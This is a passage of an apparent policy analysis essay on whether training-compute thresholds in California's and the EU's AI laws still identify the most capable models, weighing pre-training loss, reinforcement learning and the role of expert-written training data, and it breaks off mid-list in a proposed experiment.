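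Anthropic may well still be covered as a company. The statutory text in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, at least one frontier model. Nesov points out that Kaplan wrote of "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. One such model would be enough for the company-wide duties to apply. But a developer that kept every model below the line would have no duties under SB 53, even with $50 billion in revenue, because the $500 million revenue test applies only to frontier developers.

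California counts operations used in later modifications toward a model's total, so a series of upgrades to one base model could eventually cross the threshold. The definition doesn't address compute spent on a different model whose outputs the developer then uses for training. Nesov suspects that one of the 2026 models, Opus 4.8, was trained partly by distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If this guess is right, the smaller model benefits from a great deal of compute that isn't in its own total.

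California has a procedure for fixing this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three considerations favour compute over capability tests, so the department seems likelier to recommend a lower compute threshold than a different kind of threshold. Public comments for the first review closed on 1 June, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. The definition may matter less in future, because *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, recommends baseline safety standards for all AI companies.

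backslashN takes the disclosure as "really bad news" for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since a dangerous model might need fewer chips than their drafters assumed. Nesov's answer is that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and this year's better methods are worth a threefold increase in compute, then matching Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26.

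Kaplan's figures are compatible with a fairly strong link between compute and capability within one company, where the largest models may also be the best. They are much harder to reconcile with lawmakers' expectation that a fixed compute threshold chosen in 2023 would identify the most capable models.

### Pre-training loss as a rival measure

Kaplan published the figures in reply to a proposal from OpenAI to track a different quantity, pre-training loss. To measure it, a developer sets aside text that the model has never seen and has the model predict it token by token. For each token, the developer notes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all N tokens:

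loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A token that the model gave a 90% probability adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that it gave 10% adds 2.3, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which expresses the same information on another scale. A loss of 0.904, roughly that of GPT-4o on OpenAI's test text, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. Its perplexity is about 2.5, as if the model were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens each time.

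In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the seemingly varied techniques in AI harness one process, which is training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity. Under his central proposal, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had improved by a concrete, agreed amount. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, where a model typically gives the right token a probability of one half.

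Loss has one clear advantage over compute: it measures what pre-training achieved rather than the amount of computation used. If a developer finds a method that produces the same model with a third of the operations, the model's FLOP total falls by two-thirds but its loss stays the same. Kaplan's disclosure shows why a regulator might care about this difference.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The slower early period matters more here. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss barely changed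 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Yet the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The index covers all developers and the loss figures cover only OpenAI, so the comparison is rough, but capability gains sped up while loss barely changed.

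Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, tabulates the figures behind this objection, which set each model's loss against its score on a capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
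| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much larger model, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and an index score 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

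Kaplan's two further objections, as oaoage summarises them, are that developers can change the measured loss by arranging training or formatting the test differently, and that a cap on loss would lead them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A cap would also encourage them to invest more in commissioned data. Developers use most of this data after they measure loss, so a company that had reached its limit could keep buying demonstrations, tasks and rubrics without changing its measured loss.

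Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model treats a long word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39. Another model that splits the word into two tokens and gives each 50% predicts the whole word equally well, but its loss per token is only 0.69. Developers could correct for this by dividing by characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to agree on a test text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing Kaplan's article, that each company now uses its own data and only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

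### What a total of operations leaves out

Unlike loss, a FLOP total can include reinforcement learning, but a 2025 joint essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter described three problems with such totals. When the EU drafted the AI Act, they write, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute and the total was a reasonable stand-in for capability, but it has become a steadily worse one since.

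One problem is that some operations add far more capability than others for the same compute. The essay compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest tier of a collection of competition mathematics problems. Using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. The compute figures are estimates, and not all of the gain came from training, since o1 also generates more reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which took a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model.

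One would expect such high returns per operation if something besides compute contributed to them. In reinforcement learning, the obvious candidates are the tasks and the graders. Developers could find many of these ready-made for mathematics, where problems with answers already existed, but somebody has to write them for work such as valuing companies or treating patients. The essay doesn't separate the contribution of the tasks from that of the operations, so its figures can't show how much the data contributed.

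According to the essay, the usual totals of training compute leave out some of the compute used to develop a model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data with GPT-4o took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model, AI models wrote whole practice environments, including the tasks and rubrics. Training reward models also takes compute. The EU's rules count only part of this additional compute.

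The essay also endorses Hooker's concern about the tools that developers attach to a finished model. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model much better at programming without further training.

Epoch AI and its co-writers would still keep compute as a filter, for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler, but they worry that the operations regulators count will account for less and less of what makes models capable. Eventually, the total might not identify even which models to examine more closely.

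### The evidence that compute still sorts models

Training compute thresholds might fail to identify the most capable models if a small model could match a large one by reasoning for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested this by grouping models by training compute and comparing the ten best scores in each group at each length of reasoning. The groups with more training compute scored higher at every length. A model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^25 on GPQA Diamond, but it needed 1.6 million tokens of reasoning instead of 111,000. The paper estimates that matching a model with ten times the training compute generally takes about 25 times as much compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) when answering, although the token counts in this example differ by only 14-fold. In every period, scores also levelled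 off once the reasoning became long enough.

This is the best recent evidence that training compute still separates more capable models from less capable ones, and it holds across several benchmarks. But it compares averages of the top ten models in groups that each span a tenfold range of compute. Such averages hide the case that worries regulators, a single model well below the compute threshold that performs like models above it.

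The results also can't separate the effect of compute from that of data. A company that can afford ten times the compute can usually afford more experts, better graders and more careful filtering. If developers have always increased the two together, a chart of scores against compute would look much the same whether compute or data caused the improvement. Compute would then remain a good guide to capability only for developers that kept increasing both.

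Whatever its accuracy, a threshold also has to select a number of models that a regulator can handle. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that number in April 2025, when outside estimates put about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. They projected the total compute available for AI, which in their central case grows about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models (30% from 2027), then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expected this many models in all:

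| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of newly covered models grows each year, so a regulator with a fixed budget would have less time for each one. The totals don't predict any one regulator's caseload, because some of the models would fall outside its jurisdiction and Kumar and Manning's database of notable models leaves out many small ones. The forecast is also uncertain because it relies on outside estimates, and Kaplan's disclosure showed that this kind of estimate was too high for Claude.

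Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models each year. If the largest run of 2026 were 3 × 10^26 operations, Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25 and would cover many of the Claude models that California's fixed threshold misses. A moving threshold keeps the number of covered models steady, but it still ranks models by compute. As the largest run grows, the threshold rises, and a model trained with modest compute on exceptional data becomes even more likely to fall below it.

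### The same expert work in two forms

The amount commissioned data adds to a FLOP total depends greatly on how the developer uses it. Suppose a developer has a model with 100 billion active parameters (the parameters used for each token) and hires experts for 10,000 working days, about 40 years of work for one person.

In the first case, the experts write one demonstration a day, each 5,000 tokens long. The model learns to imitate them in a single pass, at 6 operations per parameter per token:

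- Tokens: 10,000 × 5,000 = 5 × 10^7
- Compute: 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP

That is three millionths of the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A single A100 chip at peak speed could do that much computation in a little over a day.

In the second case, the experts spend the same time writing 10,000 tasks with graders, one a day. The model makes 64 attempts at each task, and each attempt runs to 500,000 tokens. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes 6, which makes 8:

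- Tokens: 10,000 × 64 × 500,000 = 3.2 × 10^11
- Compute: 8 × 10^11 × 3.2 × 10^11 ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Total compute is now 2.6% of the EU threshold and more than 8,000 times as large as before, for the same amount of human work. Practising a single task takes almost as much compute as imitating all 10,000 demonstrations. Practising about 390,000 such tasks would be enough on its own to take the model past the threshold of 10^25. The true figure would be higher, because the simple formula omits the compute needed to relate each token to the ones before it, which can be large in attempts this long.

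The practice run would exceed some proposed limits on its own. Ruiloba Portilla describes a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The agreement would ban any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Practice on the 10,000 tasks would exceed that limit, while training on the 10,000 demonstrations would use 0.03% of it.

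Developers can also shift work from practice to imitation. If a company keeps one successful attempt per task and trains a second model of the same size to imitate the 10,000 successes, the second model's training takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/85 of the compute used for the original practice. The second model may not learn as much, but one founder described this shortcut to Barber and Denain.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests slowing AI by restricting the compute that companies use to improve their models, and treats work that needs little compute as negligible. That simplification seems reasonable for most engineering work, but it is right for expert demonstrations only if they mostly teach a model to present what it already knows. If 10,000 worked cases can teach a model a profession, the rule would not restrict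 one of the most effective things a company could buy.

### Complements or substitutes

How much this matters for thresholds depends on whether data can replace compute or only makes it more useful. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can readily make up for less of the other, like gas and electricity for heating a house, and complements if each is of little use without the other, like cars and tyres.

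Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that compute and human-generated data are complements in reinforcement learning. They first estimate the cost of the compute used to train on a task. At the time, xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, which they take as the value of the compute because xAI could have sold those tokens instead. They expected attempts to reach half a million tokens within a year, and assumed 64 attempts per task, as in DeepSeek's training of R1. That gives 500,000 × 64 × $15 per million, or $480 of compute per task for each training run. A developer that uses the task in five runs spends $2,400 on compute for it.

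They argued that it would make little sense to spend $2,400 running a task that cost $100 to write, because a poor grader would waste most of the compute. They predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, and that spending per task on data and compute would rise in proportion.

The three work at Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks and would benefit if developers accepted their argument. The argument also goes too far. If the inputs are complements, a developer needs enough of both but doesn't necessarily need to spend similar sums on them. Good tyres are essential to a Ferrari but cost a small fraction of its price. How much a developer should pay depends on how much better a $2,000 task is than a $100 one, and they give no measurements of that. Their more basic point, that expensive practice raises the value of a good grader, seems sound.

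A standard formula from economics shows what is at stake for a compute threshold. It is known as a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". The version here is only an illustration, since nobody has fitted these numbers to real models:

capability = (0.5 C^r + 0.5 D^r)^(1/r)

C is compute and D is human-made data. Both start at 1, so capability also starts at 1. The number r sets how easily one input replaces the other. At r = −1 they are complements, and at r = 0.5 they are fairly good substitutes. With ten times the data and the same compute, capability rises to (0.5 + 0.05)^(−1) ≈ 1.8 at r = −1 and to (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.16)^2 ≈ 4.3 at r = 0.5.

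| | Complements (r = −1) | Substitutes (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability with 10 times the data | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Capability with 10 times the data and 10 times the compute | 10 | 10 |
| Data needed to offset a tenfold cut in compute | No amount is enough | 2.8 times as much |

The bottom row matters most to a regulator because a tenfold cut in compute takes a model from California's threshold down to the EU's. If compute and data are substitutes, a developer can fully offset that cut by buying less than three times as much data. If they are complements, even unlimited data leaves the model with at most a fifth of its former capability, so a compute threshold works well as a first filter.

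Data still matters when it and compute are complements. Suppose a developer has plenty of compute but only a tenth of the data to match (D = 0.1). At r = −1 its capability is 0.18, and raising the data to 1 multiplies that by 5.5. Among companies that all have huge clusters, the one with the best data could therefore be far ahead, and their FLOP totals would not show it. The formula is useful only for moderate changes around the starting point, because at r = 0.5 it gives some capability even to a model trained with no compute.

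Both cases could also be true, but of different abilities. General reasoning may need a lot of compute regardless of the data, while a narrow skill such as drafting one kind of contract may depend mostly on examples once a model is fluent. A single value of r for "capability" would then average the two and misrepresent both.

A developer could settle much of this by training models at three or four levels of compute, with several amounts of commissioned data at each level, and testing them all on tasks absent from that data. For any score, the results would show how much data a model with a tenth of the compute needs to reach it, if it can reach it at all. Researchers wouldn't have to agree on a unit of capability, because the method only compares models with equal scores. Ruiloba Portilla used much the same method to measure the trade-off between training compute and longer reasoning. An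 experiment on data would also have to vary its quality, since 10,000 careless rubrics aren't equivalent to 10,000 careful ones.

Large developers have probably run parts of this experiment, because they need the answer to set their budgets. Without their results, outsiders could still learn something from records of each model's score, its compute at every stage, and the number of expert hours behind its data. Spending figures would be weaker evidence. In the CES model, when compute becomes cheaper relative to data, a developer spends a larger share of its budget on data if the two are complements and a smaller share if they are substitutes. But data's share could also rise just because experts had become scarce or developers had moved into new fields, so outsiders would need prices and quantities to interpret the change.

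## How far progress depends on human-made data, and whether AI-made data can replace it

Outside researchers mostly use finished models to infer how much of AI progress comes from something other than compute. They estimate how much less training compute it takes each year to reach a given level of capability. If a score that took 10^25 FLOP one year takes 2 × 10^24 the next, the gain is fivefold. Most papers call this algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) calls it "software progress" because better data can lower the compute requirement just as a better algorithm can. Either kind of improvement lets more capable models stay under a fixed compute threshold, but anyone deciding whether to oversee data as well needs to know how much of the gain comes from data.

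### How researchers estimate the gains

To compare models that have taken different tests, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put them all on one scale. They gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a simple equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The calculated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5.

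A second equation relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the part of capability that compute doesn't explain. Ho and colleagues estimated an average k of 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share methods and data and differ mainly in compute. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

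The choice of family makes a large difference, and each family contains only four models:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7–50 |

At the sixfold rate, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today (California's threshold) would require 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) in about 15 months. The same drop would take 20 months at the fourfold rate and nine months at the twentyfold rate.

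Better data is part of b because Ho and colleagues define a training recipe as algorithms and data together. A set of expert tasks that raises scores without adding much compute therefore counts as an improvement in the recipe. So does nearly all of the improvement from GPT-4o to o1. On their scale o1 is half a unit higher, and the extra compute, probably under 10%, explains less than 0.02 of a unit at k = 0.168. They left distilled models out of the estimate because such models also benefit from the compute used to train their teacher models.

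The best models gained about 0.55 units a year in total, so a rise of 0.3 in b would account for slightly more than half of that. Given the uncertainty in k, the share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

Other estimates differ even more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress at 16- to 60-fold a year, including post-training, by fitting a line to the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. Epoch AI surveyed earlier work on pre-training and found error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its own best guess for all of training is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

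Writers disagree on whether to count data as part of algorithmic progress. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60 to 80% of all AI progress and lists spending on data as a separate contributor. Ho and colleagues would include the same data in the algorithmic share. One could also count AI-made data as an algorithmic gain, since better methods produce it.

### Separating data from methods

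In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models, but explained only 32% of the variation across the whole sample. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

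If this is right, a compute threshold works well for finding the very best models but badly for finding strong models below them. But the study can't isolate the effect of data, because it counts high-quality datasets as part of a developer's "secret sauce", together with engineering skill and the use of teacher models, and gives each developer a single efficiency figure for the whole period. Like Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, it may also attribute gains to compute that came from data improving at the same time.

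The sample also ends early, and the best model in its last period is GPT-4.5, which scored below the older o1 on the capability index that oaoage tabulated. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have improved faster since April 2024, roughly when the labs turned to reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from parameters and training tokens, which leaves out the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. When they repeated the analysis on hard competition mathematics, the efficiency gap between individual models widened from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics, and custom data is one obvious way to do that.

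An experiment can change one ingredient while holding the rest fixed, which a regression can't do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran ablations, retraining small models with individual improvements removed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7.

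They attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One is the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced the LSTM. The other is a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens. When they extrapolate to 2023 compute levels, the total gain they reconstruct is 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. They leave out better data selection because they consider the estimate in the literature, a gain of at most threefold, too uncertain.

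Data may still matter despite this result. The experiments measured how well models predict text, and a commenter argues in *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data* that the benefits of better data are especially likely to show up on practical tests. Another critic, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, says the experiments tested six of the field's more than 40 innovations, and that one they left out, a training method called Muon, gives about a twofold gain by itself. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute.

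Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, picked a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because prediction loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12. Switching from the 2019 recipe (GPT-2's) to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

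This is the cleanest separation so far of the gains from data and from research on models. It favours data by a wide margin, but that margin is less certain than it looks. The best combination gave about a 15-fold saving, not the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two figures. The models also used only a millionth of the compute at the EU's threshold. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They add that research on models may have contributed most by keeping enormous training runs from breaking down, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a small experiment.

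The better data in this experiment was mostly a better selection of crawled web pages. Nobody had written it to order, and Patel and Han didn't test expert-written or AI-made data. The wider argument for data has the same problem. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 with practically the same architecture. He attributes the improvement almost entirely to Qwen3's datasets, but these are bigger as well as better, and training on more tokens takes more compute. Epoch AI finds Millidge's general case persuasive, partly because capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. However, the evidence it considers strongest concerns AI-made data and distillation.

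So a good deal of "algorithmic" progress probably is data progress, but we can't tell from these studies how much of it came from paying experts. Developers' internal records might show this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed METR its metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning and its training compute in each domain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

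The public debate about that assessment has been over how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to credit to AI and how much to compute. METR attributed 80% of it to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues for less than half, because the company would also have expanded its compute for experiments. Tadepalli's calculation makes software progress proportional to research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, with no term for purchased data. If expert tasks contributed to the acceleration, a model like this would count that contribution as labour or compute.

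### Training on expert-written tasks

A more direct approach is to train a model on expert data and measure what changes. Two early experiments used only 1,000 demonstrations each. In 2023, LIMA fine-tuned a model on carefully chosen questions and answers, and concluded that almost all of the model's knowledge came from pre-training. In 2025, s1 got strong results in mathematics from worked solutions, though a Google model had written the reasoning in them.

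Experts now also write tasks for models to practise on. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated computer parts shop in which the model works in customer support. The simulation holds more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, warranties and support tickets, and gives the model 23 tools for searching and changing them. Experts wrote the tasks and broke success down into small factual criteria, such as whether the answer identifies the power supply as too weak for the customer's graphics card.

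Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an openly available model, on 1,000 of these tasks. It made 16 attempts at each, and a second model judged which criteria each attempt met. The reward was the share of criteria met, so a partly correct answer still earned something. After a single pass through the tasks, they tested the model on 150 new tasks from the same shop, where it had to meet every criterion to pass, and on several outside benchmarks:

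| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service for another retailer) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across 32 software applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel (several software calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple (single software calls) | 91.5% | 93.5% |

On the new shop tasks, GLM 4.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5, which passed 33.5%, and matched GPT-5.1. This probably took very little compute. GLM 4.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so assuming 100,000 tokens per attempt, the 16,000 attempts would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.004% of the EU's threshold.

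The Toolathlon result is the most interesting because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with selling computer parts. The share of tasks that the model completed on all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. It also took an average of 33 steps per task, up from 28. Mehta and colleagues think the model learned general working habits, such as checking constraints and doing things in the right order.

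All six researchers work for Surge AI, a data vendor that sells this kind of environment, so they have an interest in the result. More importantly, the experiment has no comparison group in which GLM 4.6 got the same amount of practice on tasks and rubrics written by a model. Practice of any kind might teach a model to take more steps and check its work, and the paper cites an earlier study, ToolRL, in which the benefits of reinforcement learning also carried over to unfamiliar tools. Mehta and colleagues suspect that AI-made tasks contain artificial patterns that limit transfer, but they leave comparisons with such tasks and with simpler rubrics to future work.

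Even without that comparison, the experiment matters for compute thresholds, because an open model post-trained on 1,000 good tasks with very little compute matched the leading proprietary models of a few months earlier at one kind of office work. Vendors now offer this as a service. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, tells companies that they can post-train a capable open model with a fraction of the resources needed at the frontier.

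### Where a program can check the answer

Models depend least on human examples in fields where a program can check the result. For example, a proof checker can verify a proof, and a test suite can detect errors in code. A model can then learn from its own attempts without human-written solutions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its large gains in competition mathematics this way.

In 2026, AI models proved conjectures that had been open for decades. They wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody could have supplied these proofs as training data, because nobody knew them. Human data still contributed, since the models had learned from centuries of written mathematics, and mathematicians steered some of the work. The models had probably also practised on custom tasks, as Depue argues OpenAI's models did, but the proofs don't show how many tasks there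 were or who wrote them.

Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other fields. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Even in programming, automatic tests cover only part of what matters. A researcher told Barber and Denain that some solutions that pass the tests make better design trade-offs than others, but the tests don't reward the difference.

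In most professions, programs can check even less of the work. A program can check the arithmetic in the bottling company's valuation, but someone has to judge whether 5% growth is plausible for a bottler. It may take years and a lawsuit to find out whether a contract clause was well drafted. A patient can recover despite the wrong treatment, and two good editors can disagree about the same paragraph. Somebody has to decide what counts as success in such work before a model can be trained on it, and developers mostly pay experts to write those criteria into a rubric.

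A model can write a rubric too, but it may not detect what it has left out. If a model that has learned nothing about a certain drug interaction writes the criteria for a treatment plan, a dangerous plan can get full marks, and training will reinforce it. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because its rules don't depend on what the model has learned.

Grading errors do the most damage on hard tasks, such as those near the lowest pass rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at tasks it gets right 2% of the time, and the grader passes all the correct attempts but also 2% of the wrong ones. It passes 20 correct attempts and about 20 wrong ones, so about half of the attempts that training reinforces are wrong. If the model were right 30% of the time, the same grader would pass 300 correct attempts and 14 wrong ones. This is true whether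 an expert or a model wrote the rubric, so expert data is worth its price only if the experts are careful.

### How people and models share the work

Much of the data now on sale combines human and AI work. In the Surge experiment, experts wrote the tasks and criteria, GLM 4.6 produced the attempts, and another model graded them. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network and spends three times as much on running AI models (inference) as on salaries.

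"Salaries" in that ratio might cover only Mercor's own staff and leave out the contractors who produce the data. If so, the ratio doesn't show that models already do most of the work. For example, a hypothetical vendor that spends $100 million on salaries, $300 million on inference and $1 billion on contractors would have the same ratio, but almost four-fifths of that money would go to people.

Testing human-written tasks is also expensive. Under Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu's assumptions, 64 long attempts at one task cost $480 in compute. A vendor that tested every task this thoroughly before delivery could spend a huge amount on inference even if experts had written all the tasks. The figure does show that running models has become a major cost of producing data, which would have been surprising when vendors mainly sold people's ratings and demonstrations.

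Data that a developer buys as expert work may also be AI-made, perhaps with light editing. A researcher at a smaller lab described the difficulty of motivating contractors and making sure that they weren't "just using LLMs" to do the job. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them. One founder said that the company's revenue was limited only by how quickly it could produce tasks of the required quality.

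Models can produce tasks and environments much faster than people can, but the results have their own quality problems. Another researcher complained that people use AI to throw together faulty copies of websites, producing many useless environments. A model that practises on an online shop whose checkout button doesn't work may learn to work around a fault that real shops don't have. Human-written tasks can be faulty too. If a model fails every attempt at a task, the task may be very hard or impossible. One way to find out is to have a second person try to solve it without seeing the answer.

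AI-made data has a stronger record in pre-training, where a model can rewrite existing text instead of inventing it. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* describes BeyondWeb, a dataset of web pages that models rephrased into denser or better organised forms, such as questions and answers. Training on it was 7.7 times faster than training on raw web text. Rephrasing makes the supply of human writing last longer, but each page still starts from something a person wrote. Patel and Han consider it an open question whether AI-made text can sustain pre-training progress once developers have selected the best text from the web. They propose taking a small, high-quality collection and comparing a version expanded by a model with one that repeats the original text several times.

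User data is another substitute. Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes a programming tool and can turn its users' real work into training tasks without commissioning anyone to write them. A developer with many users in a profession might therefore need fewer paid experts than a newcomer does.

Foody expects demand for specialised human knowledge to grow as models become more capable. Mercor profits if he is right, but his prediction is worth taking seriously because tasks become less useful for training as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The replacements have to be harder, and fewer people can write them. But better models are also better at drafting tasks and spotting mistakes in them, so whether demand for experts rises overall probably depends on the field. Models may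 soon write nearly all of their own practice material in fields where a program can check the answers. Where experts disagree about what a good answer is, their role may shrink to writing criteria and checking samples, but it seems unlikely to disappear soon.

Replacing experts with models as a source of training data would also make compute thresholds somewhat more informative. The EU's FLOP total includes the compute used to generate training data but not the time experts spend producing it, so the total reflects more of the effort behind the data when models produce a larger share.

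### Testing human data at equal compute

A developer with a large private collection could find out how much its human data contributes. It would take one base model, make several copies, and give each copy the same total compute for further training:

- one copy practises on the company's expert-written tasks and rubrics
- one practises on the same number of tasks and rubrics written by a model
- one gets the experts' tasks with rubrics written by a model
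- one gets only public tasks

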